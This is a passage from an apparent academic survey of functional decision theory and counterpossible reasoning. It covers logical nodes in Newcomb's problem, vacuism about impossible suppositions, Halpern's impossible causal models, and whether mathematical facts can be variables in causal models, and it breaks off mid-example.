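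| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who scans the agent | Prisoner's dilemma, with a player who runs the same algorithm but has not scanned the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes one box | Defects |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates |

The middle row shows that an agent can take one box without a logical node if the predictor has scanned its circuitry, because different circuitry would have physically caused a different prediction. The agent does need a logical node to cooperate with a player whose choice is not physically affected by the agent's circuitry.

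Yudkowsky and Soares examine a related way of avoiding logical nodes, in which an agent imagines making its decisions with each of several candidate functions and then imitates the best one. They object that the predictor is predicting the agent's actual decision function, d. To keep the prediction consistent with the act, the agent has to suppose that everyone who predicts d would predict as if d behaved like the candidate. That brings back the question of what would happen if d returned something else. The objection is strongest when the predictor has a separate copy of d, because a predictor who scans the agent would discover the new function herself.

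Readers of Salamon's post argued in the comments about whether a "Platonic computation" explains anything. One compared it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. A sceptic preferred to compare the two physical processes directly, as we can call two plants similar without supposing an ideal plant. This explains how we can learn about one process from the other. But similarity alone does not determine what would change if one of the processes were different, since watering one of two similar plants does not affect the other. An agent that intervenes on an output needs a variable that changes both processes at once.

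### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares developed timeless decision theory into functional decision theory (FDT), whose central notion is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function, even if the systems have no common history. For example, if people and aliens on opposite sides of the universe have each built a working calculator, both displays depend on the same arithmetic.

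Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Correlation alone does not imply such dependence. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one had been green. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as objects, and say they refer to them mainly to simplify the exposition.

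A predictor may not run the agent's decision function. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine Death consulting an appointment book to find out where people will be. They hold that if the book is a reliable guide to where the agent will be, its entries depend on the agent's decision procedure, but they do not say the same of every prediction with a good record. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because no output of its procedure would have changed the prediction. Two predictors with equally good records can therefore require different arrows in the graph.

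### The FDT formula

In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G and an observation x, and V is the utility of the outcome. CDT selects the act a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

Yudkowsky and Soares would like to define FDT with an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and changes P to represent a world in which that sentence holds. One could then ask what the calculators would display given true(678 × 987 = 669168), or what an agent would gain given true(FDT(P, x) = a). They do not know how to define such an operator, and they cannot use ordinary conditioning instead because they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false mathematical sentences.

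Their solution is to require more of the graph. In FDT, G must show how logical variables affect other variables, in addition to the ordinary causal arrows. The do-operator can then take the place of "true":

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(N = a))

Here N is the variable in the agent's model whose name is "FDT(P, G, x)". It stands for what the decision procedure returns when its inputs are this very distribution, graph and observation. To apply the formula, the agent:

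1. finds N in its model;
2. sets N to one of the available acts, recalculates every variable downstream of N and leaves the others alone;
3. works out the expected value of V;
4. repeats this for the other acts, then returns the act with the highest value.

Although N represents the procedure's own answer, the procedure can start without knowing that answer. It needs only N's name, because it sets N to each act in turn and never has to look up which one it will return. The model also seems to have to contain itself, because N's name mentions both P and G. To address this apparent circularity, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938), which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers use the same technique to write quines, which are programs that print their own text. A quine contains instructions for reconstructing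 its text instead of a complete copy, which would have to contain another copy, and so on for ever.

The self-reference is harmless, but the formula still depends on a suitable G, and nobody has a general method for finding one. An FDT agent also uses the observation x to determine which variable to set, instead of conditioning on x as in CDT. This difference matters in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into the opaque box before choosing, but not in the standard version.

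### Newcomb's problem with a logical node

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, we can write the model as follows:

- Act = N
- Prediction = N if the predictor is accurate (probability 0.99), and the other option if she is not
- Box = full if Prediction is "one box", and empty otherwise
- V = the money the agent receives

Under do(N = one box), the agent takes one box and the box is full with probability 0.99. Under do(N = two boxes), the agent takes both and the box is full with probability 0.01. EDT obtains the same probabilities by conditioning on the act, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. An FDT agent therefore takes one box.

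A CDT agent could use the same model, but would set Act. This removes the equation Act = N and leaves N and the prediction as they were. The probability that the box is full then depends on r, the probability the agent gives to N being "one box":

| r | Probability that the box is full | do(Act = one box) | do(Act = two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
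| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row. CDT compares payoffs within a row, where one of the two acts differs from what the decision procedure returned. The FDT agent compares the payoff at the bottom of the third column with the one at the top of the fourth, and in both of these cells the act is the same as N.

Unlike EDT, FDT can compare the two options even if the agent is already certain of taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent, Fiona, who understands the theory well enough to be almost sure that she will take one box, and so is about 99% sure that the box is full. She still doesn't take both, because when she considers doing so, she sets N to "two boxes", and in the world she then imagines the box is probably empty.

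The original argument for the node does not cover this. Timeless agents could justify their impossible suppositions because they did not know which ones were impossible. Fiona is nearly certain that N is "one box", yet she still relies on what would follow if it were not. She therefore needs an account of counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory one exists.

They also argue that CDT's supposition is the odder of the two. They say that changing the act while the decision function's output stays fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. But a faulty calculator can show 3159, so CDT's supposition is coherent for a single run. The disagreement is over whether an agent should choose by imagining such a fault.

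### Two ways to intervene on a policy

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) locates this disagreement more precisely. The ordinary variables in a mechanised causal graph represent acts, predictions, payoffs and so on. Each has an additional parent variable, its "mechanism", which determines how it responds to its other parents. In the model of the gas grill, for example, the value of the flame's mechanism would be the rule that multiplies the gas level by the igniter. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, or policy.

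In MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the policy to the act and to the mechanism behind the prediction. EDT conditions on the act, CDT sets the act, and FDT sets the policy. Setting the policy also changes the prediction, so an FDT agent takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues note that this requires no special notion of causality, because the physical and logical graphs of the problem are the same. A version of CDT that chose policies instead of acts would also take one box, as Salamon's agents do when they set their innards.

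The twin prisoner's dilemma is different. Here the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code, which will compile into the same policy for both. (To compile code is to translate it into a form that a machine can run.) "Intervening on my policy" can then mean two things:

- On the physical reading, it means changing the result of compiling the code in the agent's own machine. The shared source code is a common cause of both policies, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to the agent's policy. The twin's policy stays as it was.
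- On the logical reading, it means changing how this source code compiles in every case. The agent's policy now has an arrow to the twin's policy, and the intervention changes both.

The agent defects on the physical reading, as in CDT, and cooperates on the logical reading, although the formula E(V | do(policy)) is the same in both. MacDermott and colleagues trace the difference to a general requirement that a causal model specify what it means to intervene on each variable. This is usually obvious from the variable's description, but here the word "policy" leaves it open.

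MacDermott and colleagues take the point of view of the agent who is choosing, so they draw the arrow from that agent's policy to the twin's. The twin would draw it in the opposite direction. An arrow that represents physical causation has the same direction whoever draws the graph. Yudkowsky's shared node avoids this problem, since both policies can depend on a single output.

The two readings also differ in what an experiment could reveal. To learn the effects of a physical policy, MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents and recording how the agents fare. For the logical reading, they can picture a world in which every copy of the code compiles differently, but they cannot say, even in principle, how anyone would find out what else would be true in it.

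## Suppositions that contradict mathematics

Philosophers ask about conditionals in general what else would be true if the supposition were, and the same question arises when we suppose that every copy of a program returned something different. Let f be the robot's decision function, and suppose that f returns "two boxes" on the robot's present input. The sentence "If f returned 'one box', the opaque box would be full" is a counterpossible, because f is a fixed mapping and could not have returned anything else. Kocurek points out that the supposition would be ordinary if "f" meant "whatever function the robot uses", but Yudkowsky and Soares use such names for a fixed function.

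### Why every counterpossible comes out true

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of "would" conditionals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C is true in all the worlds most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there is none in which C is false. The conditional is then true whatever C is. Both of these sentences are therefore true:

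- If f returned "one box", the opaque box would be full.
- If f returned "one box", the opaque box would be empty.

An agent cannot compare its options in this way. The option it will take has a definite outcome, but every conditional about the other option is true, including conditionals that give it conflicting outcomes.

Philosophers call the view that all counterpossibles are true "vacuism". Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends it, and shows that it follows from assumptions that do not mention similarity:

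1. The truth of "If A were so, C would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever C is. All counterpossibles therefore have the same truth value.
3. "If A were so, A would be so" is always true, even when A is impossible.
4. So all counterpossibles are true.

To avoid the conclusion, critics usually reject the first assumption and add impossible worlds, in which some mathematical falsehoods are true but not everything is. They must then say which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno treat impossible worlds as sets of sentences and rank them first by how many of their sentences conflict with the relevant background facts, then by how many a priori implications they preserve. Williamson doubts that counting sentences gives a useful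 measure when the sets are infinite.

*Counterpossible Conditionals* adds the condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. FDT violates this condition, as Kocurek notes. When an FDT agent considers a different output, it imagines an impossible world in which it still has the same algorithm. Under the condition, the possible worlds in which it has another algorithm should be closer.

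### Williamson's explanation of the apparent counterexamples

Many counterpossibles seem plainly false. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. This is impossible. Most people would deny that sick children in the Andes would have cared if he had secretly succeeded, because the children could not have known and had more serious problems.

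Williamson thinks we go wrong here because we use a shortcut. We suppose that the "if" part is true, ask whether the rest is true under that supposition, and accept or reject the conditional accordingly. Once we accept that the children would not have cared, we reject the opposite conditional. Rejecting it works well when the supposition is possible, because two opposite conditionals cannot then both be true. As *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) stresses, the false results of such a shortcut feel as intuitive as the true ones, so a theory built to fit all of them would fit errors too.

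One of Williamson's examples is "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3." This seems false because consecutive whole numbers are never both multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, 3 would divide their difference, 1, and therefore every whole number, including 290. Both derivations are correct. Williamson compares our judgement to a race in which we accept whichever conclusion emerges first. A program that evaluated its options by deriving their consequences would likewise accept whichever conclusion it derived first, which is how the "spurious proofs" of proof-based decision theories arise.

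His main evidence for vacuism comes from proofs by contradiction. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 (where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p) would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime. If impossible worlds need not contain everything that follows from what is true in them, the proof is incomplete until someone shows that the closest worlds contain these particular consequences, which no mathematician does.

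In an earlier argument, Williamson supposes that 5 + 7 is 13. Then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after subtracting 1 eleven more times, 0 would be 1, so someone who gave no right answers would have given one. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, reply that this changes one sum while keeping the rest of arithmetic. They compare it to supposing that John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, while still assuming that he wore the green one, and concluding that green would have been blue. They say we should instead suppose that the green jacket was somewhere else. They concede that it is less clear what to give up in the arithmetical case, whether the fact that 5 + 7 is 12, the rule for subtraction, or something else. An agent that has to act on the answer would need to know which of these to give up.

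Williamson also argues that ordinary "would" conditionals are about things themselves, whatever we call them. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so whatever would happen if Hesperus exploded would also happen if Phosphorus did. Likewise, "6288 + 1048" and "7336" stand for the same number, so supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000 should amount to supposing that 7336 is 7000. Interventions on logical nodes, however, depend on names. A modeller can set a node labelled "6288 + 1048" to 7000 without changing the number 7336 elsewhere in the model, and an FDT agent uses a variable's name to find the one it must set.

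Williamson considers sensitivity to names typical of statements about what somebody knows or believes. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* similarly argues that non-vacuous counterpossibles have an epistemic meaning. An epistemic reading would suit an observer who has not yet worked out what the calculators will show, but it would not help Fiona, the FDT agent who is almost sure of her own output and still relies on what would follow from a different one.

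### Problems that no algorithm can solve

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against vacuism from an established branch of mathematics. Relative computability theory compares problems that no algorithm can solve. One is the halting problem. Another is the validity problem, which is to determine which sentences are logical truths in the predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all" and "some". A third is to determine which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny holds that algorithms are abstract objects, so an algorithm that does not exist could not have existed. If so, both of these are counterpossibles:

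- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth.

Jenny takes the first to be true and the second to be false. The mathematical evidence comes from oracle machines, which are Turing machines with access to a store of correct answers to some problem. A machine with an oracle for the validity problem can decide the halting problem, but no such machine can decide arithmetical truth. The halting problem is therefore called "reducible" to the validity problem, while arithmetical truth is not.

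Several textbooks use conditionals like these to introduce reducibility, and Jenny maintains that we should understand reducibility in terms of them. If all counterpossibles were true, every undecidable problem would be reducible to every other, and the theory of reducibility could only distinguish decidable problems from undecidable ones. Jenny thinks philosophers should revise their account of conditionals rather than give up this area of mathematics.

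A vacuist can reply that the conditionals are shorthand for claims about what we could work out if we had an oracle, which seems possible, if only by magic. Jenny agrees that this reading classifies the problems correctly. But in his 1967 textbook, Hartley Rogers uses an intuitive notion of reducibility to show that one formal definition is too narrow, and only then adopts the definition with oracles. Jenny infers that readers must understand the conditionals before they learn the formal definition. Rogers's order of presentation is evidence about how people learn the concept, but it gives less support to the claim that vacuism would leave the theory without a subject, since mathematicians could still prove the same theorems about oracle machines.

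Other readings of the conditionals do worse. One takes them to be about machines that can finish infinitely many steps by spending one minute on the first, half a minute on the second, and so on. Such a machine could solve every problem whose positive cases an ordinary computer can list. Some of these problems are not reducible to one another, so this reading makes some conditionals true that should be false.

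Conditionals whose suppositions contradict mathematics can become false when we add to the supposition, unlike those in proofs by contradiction, which stay true whatever we add. For example, "If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable" is true. This conditional becomes false if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is decidable.

Jenny also gives a semantics in which each "world" is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. A world that contains a problem also contains every problem reducible to it, and a world that contains two problems also contains their combination. The actual world contains only the problems that really are decidable. To evaluate the two conditionals, we take the smallest world that contains the validity problem, which also contains the halting problem but not arithmetical truth. No explicit contradiction is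 true in any of these worlds, so conditionals that begin with one are still vacuously true.

If Jenny is right, some counterpossibles have definite and informative truth values. But the similarity between worlds comes from theorems that mathematicians had already proved about which problems are reducible to which. No comparable theorems establish what would follow if f returned "one box". Jenny's supposition also leaves all the answers to the validity problem unchanged and adds only an impossible method for finding them, while an FDT agent has to suppose that the answer itself is different.

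### What replacing an equation achieves

A structural causal model gives an answer without ranking worlds. Let S be the sum 6288 + 1048, let D₁ and D₂ be the displays of the two calculators, and let T be the display of a third machine that doubles the sum:

- S := 7336
- D₁ := S
- D₂ := S
- T := 2S

Under do(S = 7000), both calculators show 7000 and the third machine shows 14,000. In ordinary arithmetic, the same supposition would imply every conclusion. If 7336 were 7000, subtracting 7000 from both and dividing by 336 would give 1 = 0, from which we could derive that the first calculator shows 5. We cannot take these steps in the model, because it does not contain the rules of addition. The intervention removes the only equation that conflicts with the supposition, and we solve the model by evaluating each remaining equation once, so no contradiction appears.

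A Lewis-style account can give non-trivial answers in much the same way. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces worlds with "states". A state assigns a truth value to each simple sentence and includes a set of causal rules that the assignment satisfies. If the rules exclude a supposition, one moves to the most similar states in which it is true, dropping a rule if necessary. The definition doesn't restrict what the simple sentences mean, so one of them could express a false sum. Both methods avoid triviality because they treat a mathematical claim as a label that can take either truth value.

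The two methods can still disagree about what follows. In an example from Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, pressing a key makes a video-game character jump. Nobody is pressing the key, and the character is standing still. They find only that the character *might* jump if the player pressed the key, because in one of the most similar states the rule doesn't hold and the character stays still. The do-operator keeps every equation except the one it replaces, so it implies that the character *would* jump.

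The do-operator's answers depend on those other equations. Suppose we add a variable R for 1048 + 6288, which is the sum S with its terms reversed. We could write R := S or R := 7336, and both are correct in the undisturbed model. Under do(S = 7000), however, R is 7000 with the first equation and 7336 with the second. If S and R were physical quantities, we could choose between the equations by setting S and observing R. We can't set a sum, and the true values of S and R don't help us choose because they are the same in both models.

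Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises the same difficulty for decision functions. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If it had recommended A in the first, would it still have recommended B′ in the second? If not, an agent might choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second. Intervening on the first output in a graph can change the second only if the graph has an arrow from the first to the second.

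Replacing an equation therefore solves part of the problem, because it shows how to reason from a mathematical falsehood without making every statement derivable. But the do-operator takes as given how mathematical facts depend on one another, which the modeller has already decided by choosing the equations.

### Halpern's impossible causal models

In *Mathematical Explanations*, Halpern encounters the problem while trying to define when one mathematical fact explains another to a given person. An explanation should normally give the person new information. Halpern represents what a person knows by a set of causal models, each with values for its exogenous variables. The person knows whatever is true in all of them. But mathematical truths hold in every ordinary causal model, so the person would already know every theorem and could learn nothing new from one.

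His solution is to include models in which mathematical falsehoods are true. Logicians had already used "impossible possible worlds" to describe someone who cannot tell whether a 200-digit number is prime. If the number is prime, a world in which it is composite conflicts with number theory, but the person can still consider that world possible.

Halpern's main example is why 4373 is the sum of two squares. A theorem of Fermat's states that an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The number 4373 is prime, and it is 4 × 1093 + 1. The model has three variables, each of which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

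- P: is 4373 an odd prime?
- M: does it leave remainder 1 on division by 4?
- S: is it the sum of two squares?

A person who knows the theorem knows the equation for S when P = 1, since S then equals M. The theorem does not cover P = 0. Among composite numbers that leave remainder 1, 25 is a sum of two squares (9 + 16) and 33 is not. Halpern therefore lets the person consider two models possible, which differ only in what happens when 4373 is not prime:

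| Model | No intervention, P = 1 and M = 1 | do(P = 0), M = 1 | do(M = 0), P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | S = 1 | S = 0 | S = 0 |
| Second | S = 1 | S = 1 | S = 0 |

On his definition, an explanation must guarantee the result in every case the person considers possible, and it must contain nothing superfluous. Part of it must also be a cause of the result in the cases where the explanation and the result both hold. "4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1" meets these conditions. The two facts together guarantee that S = 1 in both models, and the remainder is a cause because changing it would make S equal to 0. Neither fact is superfluous, because the remainder alone does not guarantee that S = 1 if 4373 might be composite, and primality alone fails because S does not depend on it in the second model.

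Another explanation of why 4373 is a sum of two squares is that 4373 = 62² + 23². By Halpern's definition this is at best a partial explanation, because if 4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, it would still be a sum of two squares by Fermat's theorem even if this equation were false.

Halpern's two models give different results for do(P = 0), just as the two equations for R give different results for do(S = 7000). He keeps both models and lets the person assign each a probability. An agent could do the same with the two models for R. If it assigned a probability of 0.7 to the model with R := S, it would also assign 0.7 to R being 7000 under do(S = 7000). This represents the agent's uncertainty about the equations, but Halpern places no constraints on the probabilities.

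In the published version, *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) adds that the equations can encode the steps of a proof and that one model can encode several proofs. He sees no real conceptual difference between citing a remainder to explain why a number is a sum of squares and citing a year of remote learning to explain a child's poor results. But there is a fact about how the child would have done at school, and we can compare other children. To find out what would follow if 4373 were composite, we can examine other composite numbers, and this leads Halpern to allow both answers.

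### Impossible values in explanations of physical facts

Other philosophers put mathematical facts in the same model as physical ones. Kocurek mentions work by Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson that extends causal models with "noncontingent nodes", variables for facts that could not have been otherwise. Schaffer and Wilson use these nodes to study grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as when a ball is red because it is scarlet. Kocurek groups this work with *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), in which Baron and colleagues model how one mathematical fact explains another.

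In their 2017 paper, Baron and colleagues consider North American cicadas, which emerge every 13 or 17 years. The proposed explanation is that ecological conditions restrict the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and that a prime number of years keeps encounters with periodic predators to a minimum. Cicadas with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. With a 13-year cycle, they coincide only with those on cycles of 1 or 13 years. A simplified structural model needs four variables:

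- P: is 13 prime?
- E: are there periodic predators, and do conditions restrict the cycle to 12–18 years?
- O := P (does a 13-year cycle keep encounters to a minimum?)
- C := O × E (do cicadas evolve a 13-year cycle?)

In fact P = E = 1, so C = 1. The cicadas do not evolve the cycle under either do(E = 0) or do(P = 0). The two interventions are formally alike, although only E = 0 could have happened. In the procedure Baron and colleagues describe for both, one chooses what to hold fixed, changes the fact in question, and follows the consequences through everything else.

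Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that varying whether 13 is prime is entirely different from varying whether someone throws a rock at a bottle. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* objects that supposing 13 is not prime changes the structure of the numbers, so the supposition is no longer about the natural numbers. If 2 divided 13, for instance, then 12 and 13 would be consecutive even numbers.

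Baron and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that if 17 were composite, it would still come between 16 and 18 and still be the number of the Star in a tarot deck. We can also stipulate that we are talking about 17, just as we stipulate that we are talking about Nixon when we imagine a different life for him.

Stipulation settles which number the supposition is about, but it does not connect the supposition to the cicadas. If predators emerge every second year, starting in a year when the cicadas also emerge, they will emerge 12 and 14 years later and miss the cicadas, which emerge after 13. Calling 13 composite does not change this unless the passing years also follow the altered arithmetic. In the simplified model, the equation O := P assumes that they do. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* also finds the link between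 the supposition and its consequence problematic.

### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

An FDT agent calculates expected utilities, so it needs probabilities for what would happen under each supposition. Schwarz doubts that it can have them. After supposing that f returns "one box", the agent presumably remains certain of the Peano axioms, the basic laws of whole-number arithmetic. These axioms entail that f does not return "one box". Because this follows from things the agent is certain of, it must have probability 1, but the supposition gives it probability 0. The agent's probabilities then violate the standard axioms of probability. Schwarz adds that Yudkowsky and Soares also need coherent probabilities because they claim that they can adapt a theorem of James Joyce's that assumes coherence. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions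 on preference.

The conflict is easiest to see with an explicit contradiction. Let P* be the agent's probabilities after it supposes "A and not A". Then P*(A and not A) = 1. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its parts, so P*(A) = 1 and P*(not A) = 1. But the probability axioms require that P*(not A) = 1 − P*(A) = 0. Williamson uses a similar argument against probabilities for counterpossibles, and thinks that giving up the axioms to keep such probabilities would lose more than it gained.

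In a small structural model, do(S = 7000) is coherent. It assigns probability 1 to the value 7000 and probability 0 to 7336. A conflict arises when the agent's probabilities also cover the laws of arithmetic and their consequences.

Kocurek replies that the objection confuses two meanings of words such as "and" and "not". One is the meaning the agent gives them in its own thinking, and the other is the meaning the theorist gives them in stating the axioms. He writes ∧ and ¬ for the agent's words and ∩ and − for the theorist's. For example, an intuitionist logician does not accept that every statement is either true or false, so she may give "A or not A" a probability below 1. The theorist can still describe her with ordinary probabilities, in which A ∪ −A has probability 1, where ∪ is the theorist's "or". In the same way, an agent that supposes a contradiction can have

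P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1 and P*(A ∩ −A) = 0.

An agent's sentence "A and not A" can be true without the theorist accepting a contradiction, because the agent's "not" need not mean what the theorist's "not" means. For example, if adding the agent's "not" to a sentence never changed whether it was true, "A and not A" would be true whenever A was.

Kocurek proposes that supposing something impossible, in general, means shifting how we interpret our words. To evaluate a counterpossible, we look for combinations of an interpretation and a possible world that make the "if" part true, and check whether they also make the rest true. He and Ethan Jerzak have shown that, for simple languages, this approach yields the same logic as one that uses impossible worlds.

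The supposition that 6288 + 1048 is 7000 is true if the agent's "+" stands for an operation that gives 7000 for this pair of numbers and the usual result for every other pair. The theorist's arithmetic does not change. But one of the Peano axioms for addition implies that 6288 + 1048 is one more than 6288 + 1047, which is still 7335, so the agent's version of that axiom is false under the new meaning. Kocurek's reply therefore restores coherence only if the agent gives up some of the certainties that Schwarz assumed it would keep, and the reply does not determine which ones.

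Baron and colleagues reject a related view, that when we suppose 17 to be composite we are only imagining that "17" refers to another number. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when they wrote. Mathematicians asked what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions was impossible, but both were about the hypothesis itself, not a different claim with the same name. Kocurek describes his method as a way to simulate counterpossible reasoning, so he may not need to claim that people who reason this way are thinking about words.

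Jenny raises a different objection to linguistic readings. The smallest change that would make "algorithmically decidable" apply to the validity problem would add only that problem to those the term covers. To explain why the change should also add the halting problem, we have to say that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem, which is what the conditional was supposed to express.

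A similar gap remains for the robot. The sentence "f returns 'one box'" becomes true if "f" is reinterpreted as a name for g, a function that returns "one box" on the present input and agrees with f everywhere else. But the opaque box is still empty if this interpretation is combined with the actual world, in which the predictor ran the robot's actual program and got "two boxes". FDT needs to combine it with a world in which the robot and the predictor both run a program for g, so that the box is full. Kocurek accepts that only some combinations of interpretation and world are reasonable and that context determines which, but he has no general rule that would select this one.

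## Which variables a causal model may contain

Reasoning from a false supposition requires deciding which other facts change with it. For ordinary variables, causal modellers avoid part of this problem by restricting what a model may contain. One such restriction, which Woodward calls "independent fixability", is that each variable can be set to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. The variables in the gas grill example meet this condition, since someone could turn the knob to high and still smother the flame. Variables for 6288 + 1048 and 1048 + 6288 violate it, because the two sums cannot have different values. The main objection to logical nodes from within causal modelling is that they break this rule.

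### Separate settings and separate equations

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) discuss an example in which one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another records whether she says it loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying "hello" does not cause her to say it loudly. A model with both variables would also have to specify what happens when the first is set to "no" and the second to "yes", so that Martha loudly says "hello" without saying it. Halpern and Hitchcock call this intervention meaningless and doubt that a careful modeller would choose such variables.

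The usual remedy is to choose different variables. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a switch sends a train down the left or the right track, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Variables for "the train goes left" and "the train goes right" cannot be set separately, because the train cannot be on both tracks. Halpern and Hitchcock replace them with variables for whether each track is blocked, which can be set separately because either track could be blocked, or both, or neither.

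Variables can be independently fixable even if no one could carry out the interventions. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong uses Woodward's example of what would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away. Every physically possible way of moving the moon might also disturb the tides by some other route. We can still conceive of an intervention that changes only the distance, and use Newtonian mechanics to calculate the moon's pull at that distance. By contrast, Dong holds that when two variables are logically related, the effect of one on the other is undefined.

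The do-operator also relies on the equations being modular, meaning that each should still hold when something overrides the others. Lighting kerosene in the grill overrides the equation for the flame, but a flame of a given size still cooks the meat equally well. If the kerosene also burned through the gas pipe, the model would give the wrong gas level under do(Flame = 1). The grill's equations are modular because they depend on different parts of the grill, and one can tamper with the igniter without touching the valve.

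Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. But once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions, and in principle we can check those equations. A defender of logical nodes has to explain what determines which equations between mathematical facts are correct.

### What it means to raise total cholesterol

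Scientists sometimes use variables that are not separately settable without noticing the problem. Blood carries cholesterol in several forms. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) contributes to the build-up of plaque in the arteries, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) helps to clear it. If we ignore the other forms, total cholesterol is the sum of the two:

LDL + HDL = TOT

Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 120 and an HDL level of 70, in milligrams per decilitre, for a total (TOT) of 190. In an ordinary structural causal model with all three variables, we could perform do(LDL = 120, HDL = 70, TOT = 180). This replaces the three equations with constants, but no patient could be in the resulting state, because 120 and 70 do not add up to 180.

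If we instead set only the total, we could raise it from 190 to 210 by raising LDL to 140, raising HDL to 90, or some mixture of the two. More LDL makes heart disease more likely and more HDL makes it less likely, so the effect on the patient's risk depends on how we raise the total. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who introduced the example, call such an intervention "ambiguous".

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes an example of this ambiguity from medical research. Researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased the risk, and others found that it reduced the risk. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise the total, so these experiments did not all test the same change.

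A larger trial would not remove the ambiguity. Dong imagines one in which patients with medium total cholesterol are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than those with a high total. Even without random error or a hidden common cause, we could not conclude that lowering the total reduces the risk, because the result depends on how the diets lowered it. Dong adds that an intervention can be ambiguous for one effect but not for another. If some other condition depended only on the total, it would not matter how the total was made up.

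The rule that variables must be independently fixable has exceptions, since applying it everywhere would exclude many useful variables. Total cholesterol, for example, "supervenes" on LDL and HDL, which means that it cannot change unless at least one of them does. Many philosophers think that mental states supervene on brain states, and some argue that mental states therefore have no effects of their own, because the brain states already cause everything we attribute to them. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that such arguments wrongly require us to hold the brain state fixed when we ask whether the mental state has effects. We cannot do this, because the mental state cannot change unless the brain state that realises it also changes. An intervention on a supervening variable is therefore allowed to change whatever that variable supervenes on.

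This exception does not obviously extend to sums like 6288 + 1048. Such a sum has a fixed value, whereas a mental state can vary with the brain state beneath it and total cholesterol can vary with LDL.

### Constraints and disconnected equations

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends structural causal models so that they can contain LDL, HDL and total cholesterol together. A modeller specifies the variables and equations as usual, and adds a set C of permitted states. A solution must satisfy the equations and belong to C. Not every variable needs an equation, because the constraints may determine its value. An intervention can replace an equation, but it never removes a constraint.

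Their simplest example combines the work of two researchers who study heatstroke, one of whom measures temperature in Celsius (TC) and the other in Fahrenheit (TF). The exogenous variable U is 35, and HS records whether a patient suffers heatstroke:

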